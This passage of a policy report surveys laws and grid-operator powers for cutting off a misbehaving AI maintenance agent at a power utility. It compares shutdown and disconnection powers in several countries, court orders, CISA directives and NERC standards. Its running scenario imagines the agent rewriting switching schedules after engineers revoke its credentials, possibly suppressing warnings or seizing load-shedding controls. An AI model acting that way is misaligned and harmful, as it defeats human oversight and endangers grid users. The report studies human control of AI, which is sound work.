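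Carriers may also be able to refuse. The federal appeals court in Washington described the procedure as a "unified voluntary process", according to the Benton Institute's *Court won't force US to divulge secret strategy to cut mobile phone service*. The court gave the example of preventing someone from setting off a bomb by radio. A carrier would be very unlikely to object in that situation, but it might well ask more questions before disconnecting a city because of a misbehaving maintenance program.

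The procedure would also do little good in the utility's case. Officials can use it to shut down mobile service in a single tunnel or bridge or across an entire metropolitan area, but this would stop the agent only if the agent reached the equipment over the mobile network. The engineers would also lose mobile service just as they were returning to manual operation.

Outsiders can't easily judge how long the checks take, because most of the procedure is secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued for the text in 2013 and won in the trial court. The appeals court reversed in 2015, reasoning that disclosure could endanger lives, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. EPIC did obtain a redacted version.

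### Britain, India and Russia

Other governments have powers better suited to an AI failure, because officials can use them without having to establish that there is an attacker or a war. The UK's power is in section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, India's is in the Telecommunications Act 2023 and suspension rules issued in November 2024, and Russia's is in its communications law, as amended in 2019 and 2026.

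| Power | Trigger | Who orders it | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, radio clause | Proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | President | None | None in the section |
| US, wire clause | Proclaimed state or threat of war | President | Six months after the war or threat ends | Congress may try to end it sooner |
| UK | Reasonable belief that it is necessary for public safety, public health or national security | Secretary of State, through the regulator Ofcom | None unless the direction sets one | The provider can object afterwards and appeal to a tribunal |
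| India | Public emergency or public safety, plus a listed ground such as public order or state security | Home secretary of the national or a state government | 15 days | A committee of officials meets within five days |
| Russia | Threat to the stability, security or integrity of the network, or a demand from the security service | The regulator Roskomnadzor, or the Federal Security Service (FSB) | None fixed in the law | No court approval beforehand |

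In Britain, the Secretary of State issues an order under section 132 to Ofcom, which must then suspend or restrict the provider's right to operate. Ofcom cannot refuse, so this second step adds some drafting time but no real check. Ofcom's direction can be narrow because it has to name the networks, services or facilities concerned. Ofcom must give the provider a chance to object as soon as practicable after the order, and it can make the provider compensate customers. Section 132 applies only to communications providers, so ministers would need another law, such as the Civil Contingencies Act, to give orders to the utility itself.

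Of the three sets of rules, only India's provide for an unavailable signatory. If the home secretary cannot act, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank may sign, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The government must publish each order with its reasons. But the committee that reviews each order consists entirely of senior officials and need only record whether the order complied with the Act.

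In Russia, the state can carry out some shutdowns itself. Under the 2019 amendments, operators must install government-supplied filtering equipment, which Roskomnadzor can use to block or reroute traffic without waiting for the operator. This could make execution time very short. The 2026 amendment obliges operators to suspend service when the FSB demands it, in cases the president defines, and protects them from customers' claims. Operators therefore have little reason to delay and little ground to question the demand.

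### The civil liberties objection

The powers that can be used fastest are also the easiest to abuse. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls the section 706 powers "nebulous". A President who wanted to silence critics could call almost anything a public peril, and the order would take effect without anyone else's approval. Opderbeck wrote his 2012 article soon after Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, tried to stop an uprising by shutting down internet access. He warned that such a power could become as dangerous to democracy as a hacker's attack on the power grid.

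In August 2011, officials of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, cut mobile service in four stations for three hours because of a planned protest over a fatal shooting by one of its officers. In its lawsuit over Procedure 303, EPIC argued that the ability to shut down a whole network "threatens both freedom of speech and public safety" (*Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff’s Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*). The safety concern also applies to a shutdown during an AI failure, since people without phone service cannot call an ambulance or receive a warning.

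Supporters of emergency powers can reply that review can come after the order. Waiting for a judge's approval may take longer than the failure takes to spread, and a judge who hears the case the next morning can still end an unjustified shutdown. The 2010 Senate bill took roughly this approach, with Congress as the reviewer. The President would have had to notify Congress before declaring an emergency, or as soon as possible afterwards if the attack left no time. Emergency measures would have had to be the least disruptive that would work, and would have expired after 30 days unless the President extended them. Congress would have had to approve any extension beyond 120 days. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil liberties group, still worried that the bill included authority to limit internet traffic on private systems, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president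 emergency Internet power* (2010).

Review after the fact works better against a long shutdown than a short one. The BART cut-off had achieved its purpose within three hours, long before any of the review bodies in these laws would have met. The prospect of review may still deter an official who expects to lose, but only if the reviewers are independent and can see the reasons for the order. India's reviewers are not independent of the government, and most of Procedure 303 is secret. The free-speech objection is much weaker when an order disconnects a utility's control computers, because hardly anyone uses those to speak. Narrowing what an order can disconnect probably protects free speech better than adding judicial review afterward.

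In 2019 Senators Rand Paul and Ron Wyden introduced the REPUBLIC Act, which would have repealed section 706. In September 2020 Paul and a bipartisan group of senators proposed amending the section instead, as Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies* notes. Neither bill passed. West thinks repeal would be wise but shortsighted on its own, because it would end the argument over section 706 but leave the President with no clear quarantine power.

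### Isolating one sector

Most of these laws define what officials can shut down by place, company or equipment, but officials facing the AI failure would want to disconnect only the electricity sector. Procedure 303 can't do that because it cuts off service to everyone in an area.

Section 706 comes closer to authorizing the disconnection of a particular utility than the Senate committee's doubts suggest. The President may close "any" facility or station, so an order could name specific ones, and the clauses are not limited to telephone companies. If a utility runs its own licensed radio links, the President could probably close those in a national emergency, but could not close its cables without a threat of war. Many of the cables a utility uses also carry other customers' traffic, so closing one would also cut off hospitals and banks.

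In Britain, Ofcom could restrict a provider "in the respects set out in the direction", which seems broad enough to let it order a carrier to stop serving power companies while still serving everyone else. India's Act more explicitly allows the government to suspend service to or from a "class of persons". Electricity companies could be such a class, although the 2024 rules also require each order to define a geographical area. Russia's filters can block particular internet addresses, so Roskomnadzor could isolate one sector if it had a reliable list of that sector's addresses.

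Carriers know which accounts belong to power companies, but not which cloud computers run a power company's AI agent. Suspending the company's account would cut the agent's connection to the company, but it could also block engineers' remote access to equipment they needed to repair.

Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2009, which would have explicitly authorized the President to order the disconnection of any critical infrastructure information system "in the interest of national security". The bill did not require a war or an attacker, set no time limit on the disconnection, and provided for no review. After protests about an internet kill switch, its sponsors rewrote it around emergency plans that government and industry would draft together, but Congress did not pass that version either.

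## Court orders and emergency powers over companies and their computers

Suppose the cloud company that hosts the maintenance agent also runs copies of it for a hospital group and a bank. Neither grid law nor communications law gives officials a clear way to make those companies disconnect their own computers. In the United States, officials would probably have to ask a judge for an order, which researchers at Brown University also considered the realistic route. Federal cybersecurity officials can order a disconnection within hours, but only at government agencies. Australia and Britain have emergency powers that cover private hospitals, banks and data centres, although Britain has never used its powers.

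### Temporary restraining orders

A temporary restraining order is a court order that requires someone to act, or stop acting, until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. A judge can issue one only as part of a lawsuit, so the officials first need a legal claim against the company. A state attorney general might argue that the running agent is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. The utility might base its claim on its customer contract with the cloud company. Federal judges usually consider how likely the claim is to succeed, whether the harm would be irreparable, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and what serves the public interest.

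Judges can act without hearing the other side, but only on stricter conditions. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, a guide to the federal rule on these orders, the applicant must give specific facts in a sworn statement showing that "immediate and irreparable injury" will happen before the other side can be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing what they did to notify the other side and why the judge should not wait.

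An AI failure could meet this standard more easily than the "malicious act" standard in section 215A. The utility's engineers could swear that the agent is changing schedules and that revoking its credentials did not stop it, even if they don't know why. It would be harder to show that there is no time to hear the cloud company, because its lawyers can probably join a call within an hour and most judges would want them on it. Someone also has to write the sworn statement, and the engineers who know the facts are trying to contain the failure.

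The rule sets no deadline for the judge to decide. Many federal courts keep a judge on call outside office hours, so an order the same night is possible but not guaranteed. *Rule 65. Injunctions and Restraining Orders* (2013) requires a judge who acts without notice to record the hour, explain why the injury is irreparable, and set an expiry no more than 14 days away. The judge can extend the order once for a similar period if there is good cause. The company gets quicker independent review than under any other power in this section. It can ask the court to cancel the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows, and the fuller hearing takes priority over almost everything else on the judge's calendar, according to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*.

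A restraining order is a poor tool for cutting off a whole sector. It binds only the parties, their staff and agents, and anyone actively working with them who knows about it, according to the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. An order against one cloud company would not bind a competitor that hosts its own copy of the agent. The judge must also describe the required action in reasonable detail, so "stop the AI" would be too vague. The officials would have to name the accounts or systems to disconnect, and at nine in the evening they may not know which ones those are.

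Cost could also slow state officials. An applicant must normally put up money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. The rule exempts the federal government but not states. Judges can set the amount very low, though a cloud company facing the loss of a large customer would argue for a high one.

### Search warrants against hijacked computers

A restraining order depends on the company to carry it out, whereas a search warrant can let federal agents disconnect the computers on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* describes how the Justice Department has often used warrants against botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals or foreign governments have secretly taken over.

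A warrant normally covers property in one court district, so it would not reach thousands of infected devices across the country. Since 2016, Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41 has let one magistrate judge authorise remote searches and seizures when criminals have damaged computers in five or more districts. Agents need probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the computers contain evidence of a crime or the means of committing it. A magistrate can approve a warrant by telephone, so getting one can be quick.

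The FBI used this route against the KV botnet, which foreign state-sponsored hackers had built from home and small-office routers. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, an agent asked a federal court in Houston for permission to search and seize the infected routers. The public timeline runs as follows:

- On 24 May 2023 Microsoft and several governments publicly identified the hackers, a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon.
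- In December 2023, with the court's approval, the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of US routers and blocked their contact with the botnet.
- On 31 January 2024 the Justice Department announced the operation.

More than six months passed between the public identification of the hackers and the disconnection. Most of that time went to investigation and technical preparation, including tests of the commands on the same models of router, so the dates are weak evidence of how fast a judge can sign an order. The block was also temporary, because restarting the router undid it and left the device open to reinfection.

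The government has since used the same method on very different scales. In January 2024 it cleared hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence had been using, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*. On 19 March 2026 the department announced, with Canada and Germany, that it had dismantled the infrastructure behind four botnets of more than three million devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers in that case. Targeting the machines that control a network is usually quicker than cleaning every device in it, which would also be a reason to target the cloud company that hosts an agent.

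But a warrant requires a suspected crime. For a multi-district warrant, investigators must suspect a violation of the federal law against damaging computers, which depends on what a person knew or intended. A warrant would therefore be available if someone hijacked the maintenance agent, but probably not if the agent went wrong by itself. An early suspicion of hacking might be enough, as with a grid security emergency, but for a warrant investigators would first have to persuade a judge.

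### CISA's emergency directives

CISA can order a federal agency to disconnect a system without going to court. Its power comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency directive to the head of an agency. The Secretary can do this in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that seriously endangers an agency's information security. That standard is low, and an unexploited flaw can meet it. The directive can require any lawful action to protect the affected system.

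Congress wrote the Act to protect the government's own information, so the directives do not bind private companies. Congress also excluded military and intelligence systems from CISA's authority. CISA could therefore order the Department of Veterans Affairs to disconnect its hospitals from the agent, but it could not order a private hospital to do the same.

The best-known directive followed the discovery that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, network-management software made by SolarWinds. The security company FireEye published its findings on Sunday 13 December 2020. That night CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or power down affected versions immediately and to report back by noon on Monday. But the tampered updates had been going out since about March, so the hackers had roughly nine months before CISA could issue the order.

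On 25 September 2025, CISA issued Emergency Directive 25-03 after hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Cisco firewalls. The hackers' access could survive a reboot or a software upgrade. The directive gave agencies until the end of the next day to check their public-facing devices. They had to disconnect compromised devices immediately but leave them powered on to preserve evidence. By 30 September, they also had to remove devices that Cisco was about to stop supporting.

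Most directives order repairs instead. In February 2026 CISA gave agencies one day to list certain Cisco networking systems and about two days to update them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). Agencies can meet a repair deadline only if a repair exists, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. Wiley was discussing another directive, whose three-day limit for the most dangerous flaws it called "extremely aggressive". A vendor is unlikely to have a patch ready for an agent that has just started misbehaving, so disconnection would be the more realistic instruction.

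CISA has some indirect influence over cloud companies, because the Act covers systems that contractors run for an agency. On the evening of the February directive, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, emailed every provider in its marketplace. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) told them that this was "a real emergency" and that they had to act. If the agent's host were in that marketplace, CISA could probably get the agent off federal systems that night, but the hospital group's copy would keep running unless the company chose to stop it.

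### Australia's government assistance measures

Under Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, the home affairs minister can authorize an order for a private company to disconnect its computers, or authorize government specialists to do it. The act covers eleven sectors, including energy, healthcare, banking, and data storage and processing.

The minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it affects critical infrastructure. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to the country's social or economic stability, defence or national security, unless the incident relates to a declared national emergency. Finally comes a last-resort test, under which no existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide "a practical and effective response". Nothing in these conditions requires an attacker. The minister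 can then authorise the head of the home affairs department, called the Secretary, to use three measures:

- An information-gathering direction makes a company hand over what it knows about the incident.
- An action direction makes a company do something, or stop doing it. The company must be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and the direction must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.
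- An intervention request sends in the Australian Signals Directorate, which can alter or delete programs and disconnect or remove computers. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree, and an action direction must not be a practical and effective alternative.

Intervention requests are available only for cyber security incidents, which must involve unauthorised access, modification or impairment. An agent that keeps rewriting schedules after engineers revoke its credentials would probably qualify. A forecasting model that does its authorised job badly probably would not, but the minister could still use an action direction against it.

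The reasonable-steps condition may matter most in practice. If the hospital group's engineers are already working on the problem, the minister has to conclude that keeping the agent connected while they work is unreasonable, or that they are unable to do what is needed. A company that wants another two hours therefore has a respectable argument for waiting.

Parliament paid unusual attention to speed. Normally the minister must send the company a draft and invite a reply within 24 hours, but can skip this step if the delay would frustrate the measure. In the earlier example, where bad schedules reach a neighbouring utility after six hours, the consultation alone would make the order too late. If putting things in writing would take too long, the application, the ministers' agreement, the authorisation and the final direction can all be oral, so a few telephone calls could be enough. Written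 records are then due within 48 hours. However, the home affairs minister must exercise the power personally, so an official cannot sign if the minister is unreachable.

An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, and the minister can issue another. An individual who disobeys an action direction risks two years in prison. A company that obeys in good faith is protected from claims for damages. The protection also covers its contractors, so a cloud company should be less reluctant to suspend a customer. If a company refuses to let the Directorate in, police may use reasonable force against property but not against people.

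Review happens afterwards, mostly within government. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, must receive each authorisation within 48 hours, and the Secretary must report on the incident to a parliamentary committee. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that companies cannot challenge these measures under the main statute for reviewing government decisions. They can still go to the High Court under the constitution, but this is slower and narrower than asking an American judge to cancel a restraining order on two days' notice.

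Slay (2026) found in the *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* that the Act does not explicitly address AI risks and that people in the regulated industries see it as too slow and reactive. Many wanted it to explicitly cover AI services and the largest cloud providers. The minister can clearly order an Australian hospital to disconnect from the agent, but the minister's authority over the agent's developer is less certain.

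The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) proposes a separate power that comes closer to addressing this problem. The minister could order companies, or a whole class of them, to disable or isolate a risky vendor's technology. But before directing a class, the minister would have to publish a notice inviting submissions, which suits the planned removal of a distrusted supplier better than an emergency.

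### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Britain's power is broader but much less ready for use. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament. The King formally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging for the King to do so would cause serious delay. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* notes that this minister would usually be the home secretary.

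An emergency includes any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare by disrupting health services, communications, transport, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. That covers the hospital group and the bank, whether the cause is a hacker or a faulty program. Ministers must then pass the "triple lock" test, which the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) summarises. An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen; the measures must be necessary and urgent; and they must be appropriate and proportionate. The minister must also declare that the regulations are compatible with human rights law.

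The British last-resort rule gives more weight to time than the Australian one. Under section 21 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, ministers can duplicate a power they already have if relying on the existing law would risk serious delay. An Australian minister must be satisfied that no existing system could respond effectively, which is harder to establish in an hour.

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse 30 days after they were made, although ministers can make new ones.

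No government has ever used Part 2, even for COVID-19. The Cabinet Office explains that ministers prefer sector-specific laws, which the people affected already know, and tells planners not to assume that Part 2 powers will be available. Officials would therefore be drafting the first Part 2 regulations while the failure spread, though a template could cut the drafting time considerably. Once the regulations were in force, individual disconnections could follow quickly, because regulations can authorise a minister to give oral orders. The government has been reviewing the Act since July 2026, partly because the COVID-19 inquiry asked whether Part 2 could be used until Parliament passes a more specific law.

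| Power | Reach | Proof | Fastest order | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US restraining order | Named companies and those acting with them | Sworn facts showing immediate, irreparable injury, plus a legal claim | Same day, if a judge is available | Judge beforehand, then an early hearing |
| US search warrant | Computers linked to a suspected crime | Probable cause | Same day, after investigation | Judge beforehand |
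| CISA directive | Federal civilian agencies and systems run for them | Known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident | Hours | None beforehand |
| Australian action direction | Companies in eleven sectors | Serious national risk, an unwilling or unable company, no other effective system | A few telephone calls | Watchdog and parliamentary committee afterwards |
| Australian intervention | Computers in the same sectors | The same, plus a cyber incident and the failure of lesser measures | A few more calls, to two other ministers | The same |
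| UK regulations | Almost any organisation | The triple lock | Untested; depends on drafting | Parliament within seven days of receiving them |

### Sectors without a quick power

In the United States, no federal official has clear authority to quickly disconnect private hospitals, food distributors, commercial cloud providers or data centres. The Commerce Department applied export law to an AI developer, Anthropic, in a June 2026 letter, but that law does not let the department disconnect a hospital.

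Some other sectors are better covered. The Transportation Security Administration can issue immediate security directives to pipelines, railways and airlines. Federal bank regulators can serve a temporary order that takes effect at once, but they must show a threat to the bank's finances or its depositors. That test might cover an agent corrupting payment records but not one using the bank's network to attack other companies. The Environmental Protection Agency can give a water company emergency orders when contamination threatens people's health. This power would apply if an AI mishandled the chemicals, but not if it only shared the company's network.

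State health departments can often suspend a hospital's licence in an emergency. That would stop it treating patients without necessarily disconnecting a single computer.

To cover the whole hospital sector, officials would have to bring a court case against each of its thousands of owners. They would do better to seek one order against the cloud company that hosts the agent. That order would remove the agent from every hospital that uses that host and leave the hospitals open.

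## What grid operators can disconnect on their own authority

Grid operators can disconnect customers without asking a court, a minister or the President. North American reliability standards require them to act when the grid is in danger and require the companies below them to obey, so an engineer on shift can give a binding order by telephone. But the authority exists to keep the grid running, and operators normally use it when they can measure a physical problem, such as an overloaded line or a shortage of power. In the case of the maintenance agent, operators could do more to protect neighbouring utilities than to stop the AI.

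### Who can give orders to whom

NERC writes the standards, FERC approves them, and either can enforce them. Congress made the standards mandatory, as FERC noted when it approved the current emergency standard. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

The reliability coordinator has the highest operating authority over a region. Under it, transmission operators each run the high-voltage lines in one area, and balancing authorities keep generation equal to demand. Local utilities and power stations take instructions from all three. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for example, is both reliability coordinator and balancing authority for most of the state.

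NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017), standard IRO-001-4, requires the coordinator to protect reliability in its region by acting directly or by issuing "Operating Instructions". A company must comply unless the instruction is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and it must tell the coordinator if it cannot comply. NERC's *Transmission Operations*, standard TOP-001-6, gives transmission operators and balancing authorities similar power over local utilities and power stations. A transmission operator must also help another operator that asks, if it can, provided the requesting operator has already taken comparable emergency steps.

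A coordinator can order a disconnection without a declared emergency or proof of what caused the problem. A utility cannot refuse merely because it doubts the coordinator's diagnosis. Giving the order can therefore take as little time as a phone call. Any dispute comes afterwards, when investigators can listen to the recordings that both sides must keep for 90 days.

### Time limits

The strictest deadline applies to overloads that could cause cascading outages across a wide area. For each such danger, engineers set an "interconnection reliability operating limit" and a maximum time the grid may exceed it, which NERC's glossary caps at 30 minutes. The decision, the instruction and the switching must all happen within that time. They took three hours and 20 minutes in the earlier hypothetical example.

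| Duty | Who must do it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the most serious overloads | Transmission operator | The time set for that limit, at most 30 minutes |
| Reassess the state of the system | Transmission operator | At least every 30 minutes |
| Pass on an emergency notification to others in the region and neighbouring coordinators | Reliability coordinator | 30 minutes |
| Update the coordinator during a serious power shortage | Balancing authority | At least every hour |
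| Disconnect customers by hand | Transmission operator and local utility | No fixed number |

The last two rows and the notification deadline come from NERC's *Emergency Operations* (EOP-011-4, 2026). The standard requires only that operators be able to disconnect customers "in a timeframe adequate for mitigating the Emergency". That makes sense for an overload, because engineers can calculate how long an overheated line will last, but nobody could make the same calculation for a misbehaving agent.

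### From the first alert to load shedding

In a power shortage, operators work through three levels of Energy Emergency Alert. Only a reliability coordinator can declare an alert, on its own initiative or at the request of a balancing authority that is running short of power.

At level 1, all available generation is in use and the balancing authority is worried about its reserves. At level 2, it can no longer meet its expected needs and starts to reduce demand. At level 3, it can no longer maintain its minimum reserves, and operators are disconnecting customers or may soon do so.

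MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022) sets out what the grid operator for much of the central United States does at each of these levels. At level 1 it tells power stations to start idle units. At level 2 it calls on customers who have agreed to cut their demand, uses its reserves, buys emergency power from neighbours and asks the public to use less. It also prepares for level 3, when it disconnects customers area by area in rolling outages.

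A balancing authority has to use every available generator and demand-reduction contract before it requests level 3. However, in a sudden shortage the coordinator can declare level 3 without going through the lower levels first. The alerts cover only shortages, so if a line is overloaded while there is plenty of power, the transmission operator can shed load without an alert.

In manual load shedding, the local utility follows a prewritten plan to disconnect the circuits feeding particular neighbourhoods. The plan should avoid customers that the grid depends on, such as gas facilities that supply power stations. It should also avoid, as far as possible, the circuits that automatic relays would disconnect. Otherwise, an operator could disconnect those circuits manually and leave the relays with too little to disconnect later. A local utility has 30 months to comply with the planning requirement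 after its transmission operator first tells it to take part, so it may not have a plan yet.

### Why automatic relays are fast

The North American grid runs at 60 hertz (cycles per second). When demand exceeds generation, generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse. Underfrequency relays are meant to stop the decline by disconnecting blocks of customers at preset frequencies.

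In February 2021, relays in Texas were set to disconnect 5% of demand if grid frequency fell to 59.3 hertz, another 10% at 58.9 and another 10% at 58.5. Such relays typically act in about a second. Other relays disconnect demand when voltage falls.

The relays are fast because engineers chose years earlier which customers to disconnect and at what grid frequency. During an emergency, a relay only has to measure the frequency and open a switch. The relays are circuit breakers of the kind Gruetzemacher describes, but false alarms are less of a risk than with most, because frequency is easy to measure and rarely low for harmless reasons.

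The same design makes the relays useless against an AI agent that has not yet disturbed the grid. At nine in the evening, the maintenance agent is rewriting schedules for later, but the frequency is still 60 hertz, so the relays do not trip. Nobody has an equally simple measurement for whether an AI system is under control.

Automatic disconnection also creates a new target for attack. NERC applies cybersecurity standards to shared control systems that can shed 300 megawatts (MW) or more of load "without human operator initiation". An agent that gained control of such a system could cause the kind of blackout the relays are meant to prevent.

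### Ohio, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 is the best-documented case of operators who could have shed load in time and did not. It began in northern Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy. The official US-Canadian investigation reconstructed the afternoon almost to the second:

- At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed without warning the operators.
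- At 3:05 a major transmission line sagged into a tree and disconnected. A second did the same at 3:32 and a third at 3:41.
- At about 3:42, after outsiders had telephoned to report trouble, FirstEnergy's operators began to recognise that their computers were not showing them what was happening.
- Just before 4:06 the overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnected, and the failure spread out of Ohio.
- By 4:13 most of the cascade was over, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

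The investigators concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this. They had an hour to act after the first line failed and 24 minutes after the third, but for most of that time they didn't know they were in an emergency. MISO, their reliability coordinator, gave them little help because one of its analysis tools wasn't working for much of the afternoon.

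FirstEnergy also had no automatic undervoltage relays in the area that could have shed load without the operators. NERC later told the company to make sure it could shed 1,500 MW within ten minutes of an instruction. With that capability, an order at 3:42 would have taken effect by 3:52, with about 14 minutes to spare. The reliability standards were voluntary in 2003, and Congress responded to the blackout by making them mandatory in 2005.

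Ohio is a discouraging precedent for an AI failure. The faulty software there was an ordinary alarm program that stopped working. An AI agent that altered records or suppressed warnings could leave operators with an even less accurate picture of the grid, and more legal authority would not help them see the problem.

### Texas, February 2021

ERCOT's operators had a much clearer view of the emergency on 15 February 2021. A winter storm had driven up demand while power stations and their gas supplies froze. ERCOT declared alert level 1 at 12:15 a.m., level 2 at 1:07, and level 3 at about 1:20, when it ordered utilities to disconnect the first 1,000 MW.

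The first cuts ERCOT ordered were too small. Power stations kept failing, and at about 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. Many generators were set to disconnect if it stayed below that level for nine minutes. ERCOT ordered much larger cuts, and the frequency recovered to that level after four minutes and 23 seconds. After another four minutes and 37 seconds, more generators could have disconnected, which would probably have brought down the whole Texas grid. The lowest frequency was 59.302 hertz, barely above the setting of the first automatic relays. Within an hour of the first order, the cuts totaled about 10,500 MW.

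The first order to disconnect customers came 13 minutes after level 2. Utilities then carried out the larger cuts within minutes, because each already had an assigned share of any load shedding and everyone could see the frequency falling. Nobody had to determine who or what had caused the drop before acting.

The cut-off saved the grid, but more than 4.5 million people lost power, many of them for days because utilities could not rotate the outages as planned. More than 200 people died in the storm and the outages. Utilities also cut electricity to some gas facilities, which reduced the fuel reaching power stations. NERC's *Statement on February FERC Open Meeting* links the current emergency standard and a companion planning standard to three key recommendations from the investigation. An official considering a similar cut-off to contain an AI would have to expect comparable harm if it lasted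 as long, and would have no frequency reading to show that the alternative was worse.

### Disconnecting data centres

A coordinator that wanted to disconnect the data centre hosting the agent would have to instruct the company that supplies the data centre to open the switch. It could not order the data centre itself to stop drawing power, because IRO-001-4 requires transmission operators, balancing authorities, power-station operators and local utilities to obey the coordinator, but not their customers.

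Regulators are starting to close this gap. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres and other large computing sites. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) told grid operators to set up direct communications with these sites and issue them instructions to prevent emergencies. Grid operators had to report what they had done about the alert, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring its advice.

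On 16 July FERC directed NERC to write mandatory standards, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*. Six days later, data centres in Northern Virginia with a combined demand of 3.8 gigawatts dropped off the grid run by PJM, which covers a region from New Jersey to Illinois. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that PJM called it the largest such event in its history. A sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage, so an order to disconnect many data centres at once could endanger the grid. Operators would want to disconnect them in stages, which takes longer.

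NERC's proposed rules would create a new category, "Computational Load Operator", for whoever runs a site used mainly for computing, such as AI training or deployment (Mali, 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*). One of the three proposed standards, CLO-002-1, covers instructions to these operators and how they respond. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In May, NERC had been considering registering sites as small as 20 MW.

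Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals on data centres to FERC in November. If FERC approves NERC's standards, a grid operator could call a data centre directly, but still only for reasons of grid reliability.

Texas has gone further with Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025 and covers customers with a demand of 75 MW or more. If a large customer connects after 31 December 2025, its utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting its supply when ERCOT orders load shedding. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can also require large customers with backup generators to run them or reduce their demand, after reasonable notice, much as grid operators could under the section 202(c) orders of 2026. The legislature also created a paid service for large customers who agree in advance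 to reduce demand.

The compulsory disconnection, which some press reports called a "kill switch" for data centres, is not a reliable way to stop an AI. ERCOT can use it only when the grid is short of power, and a data centre with working generators can keep computing after its supply is cut. The legislature left the details to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which opened rulemakings in 2025 on connecting large customers and on the paid service. Rules under these provisions can settle how utilities install the equipment and how much notice ERCOT gives, but they cannot extend ERCOT's power beyond managing shortages to shutting down a suspect AI.

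The equipment could still be useful to officials with a different legal power. A remotely controlled switch that a utility installed for load shedding would work just as well under a court order, and would reduce the time needed to carry out the order to minutes.

### When voltage and frequency are normal

At nine in the evening, the agent has changed the schedules but the power is still on. Grid operators can act before anything physical goes wrong, and the argument that they can is stronger than the alert levels suggest. When FERC considered an earlier version of the coordinator's standard, it said instructions should be mandatory "at all times, and not just during emergencies". NERC quotes that passage to explain the current wording. FERC's example was a decision to alter or maintain the state of equipment on the transmission network, the kind of decision operators face if an agent might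 open the wrong switches.

NERC's glossary also defines an emergency broadly enough to include some threats that have not yet caused a failure. An emergency is an abnormal condition that requires immediate action to prevent or limit a failure of transmission or generation that could harm reliability. Bad switching schedules due to take effect within hours could reasonably count. CAISO, California's grid operator, recognises both transmission and energy emergencies, and may restrict maintenance work to prevent either.

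The coordinator could probably order several measures that night. It could cancel the planned outages the agent has been rearranging, which operators' emergency plans must already provide for. It could tell the utility to leave its lines and switches as they are and to check every change by telephone. If the coordinator had good reason to expect damaging switching, it could order the utility to open its lines to its neighbours. Engineers would first have to check that this would not overload other lines or black out the utility's own customers.

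None of these orders would stop the agent itself. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command to change or preserve the state of bulk grid equipment, such as a line or a generator, which does not cover revoking an agent's credentials or disconnecting a cloud account. A coordinator could ask a utility to do either, and the utility would probably agree, but a refusal would not clearly violate the standard.

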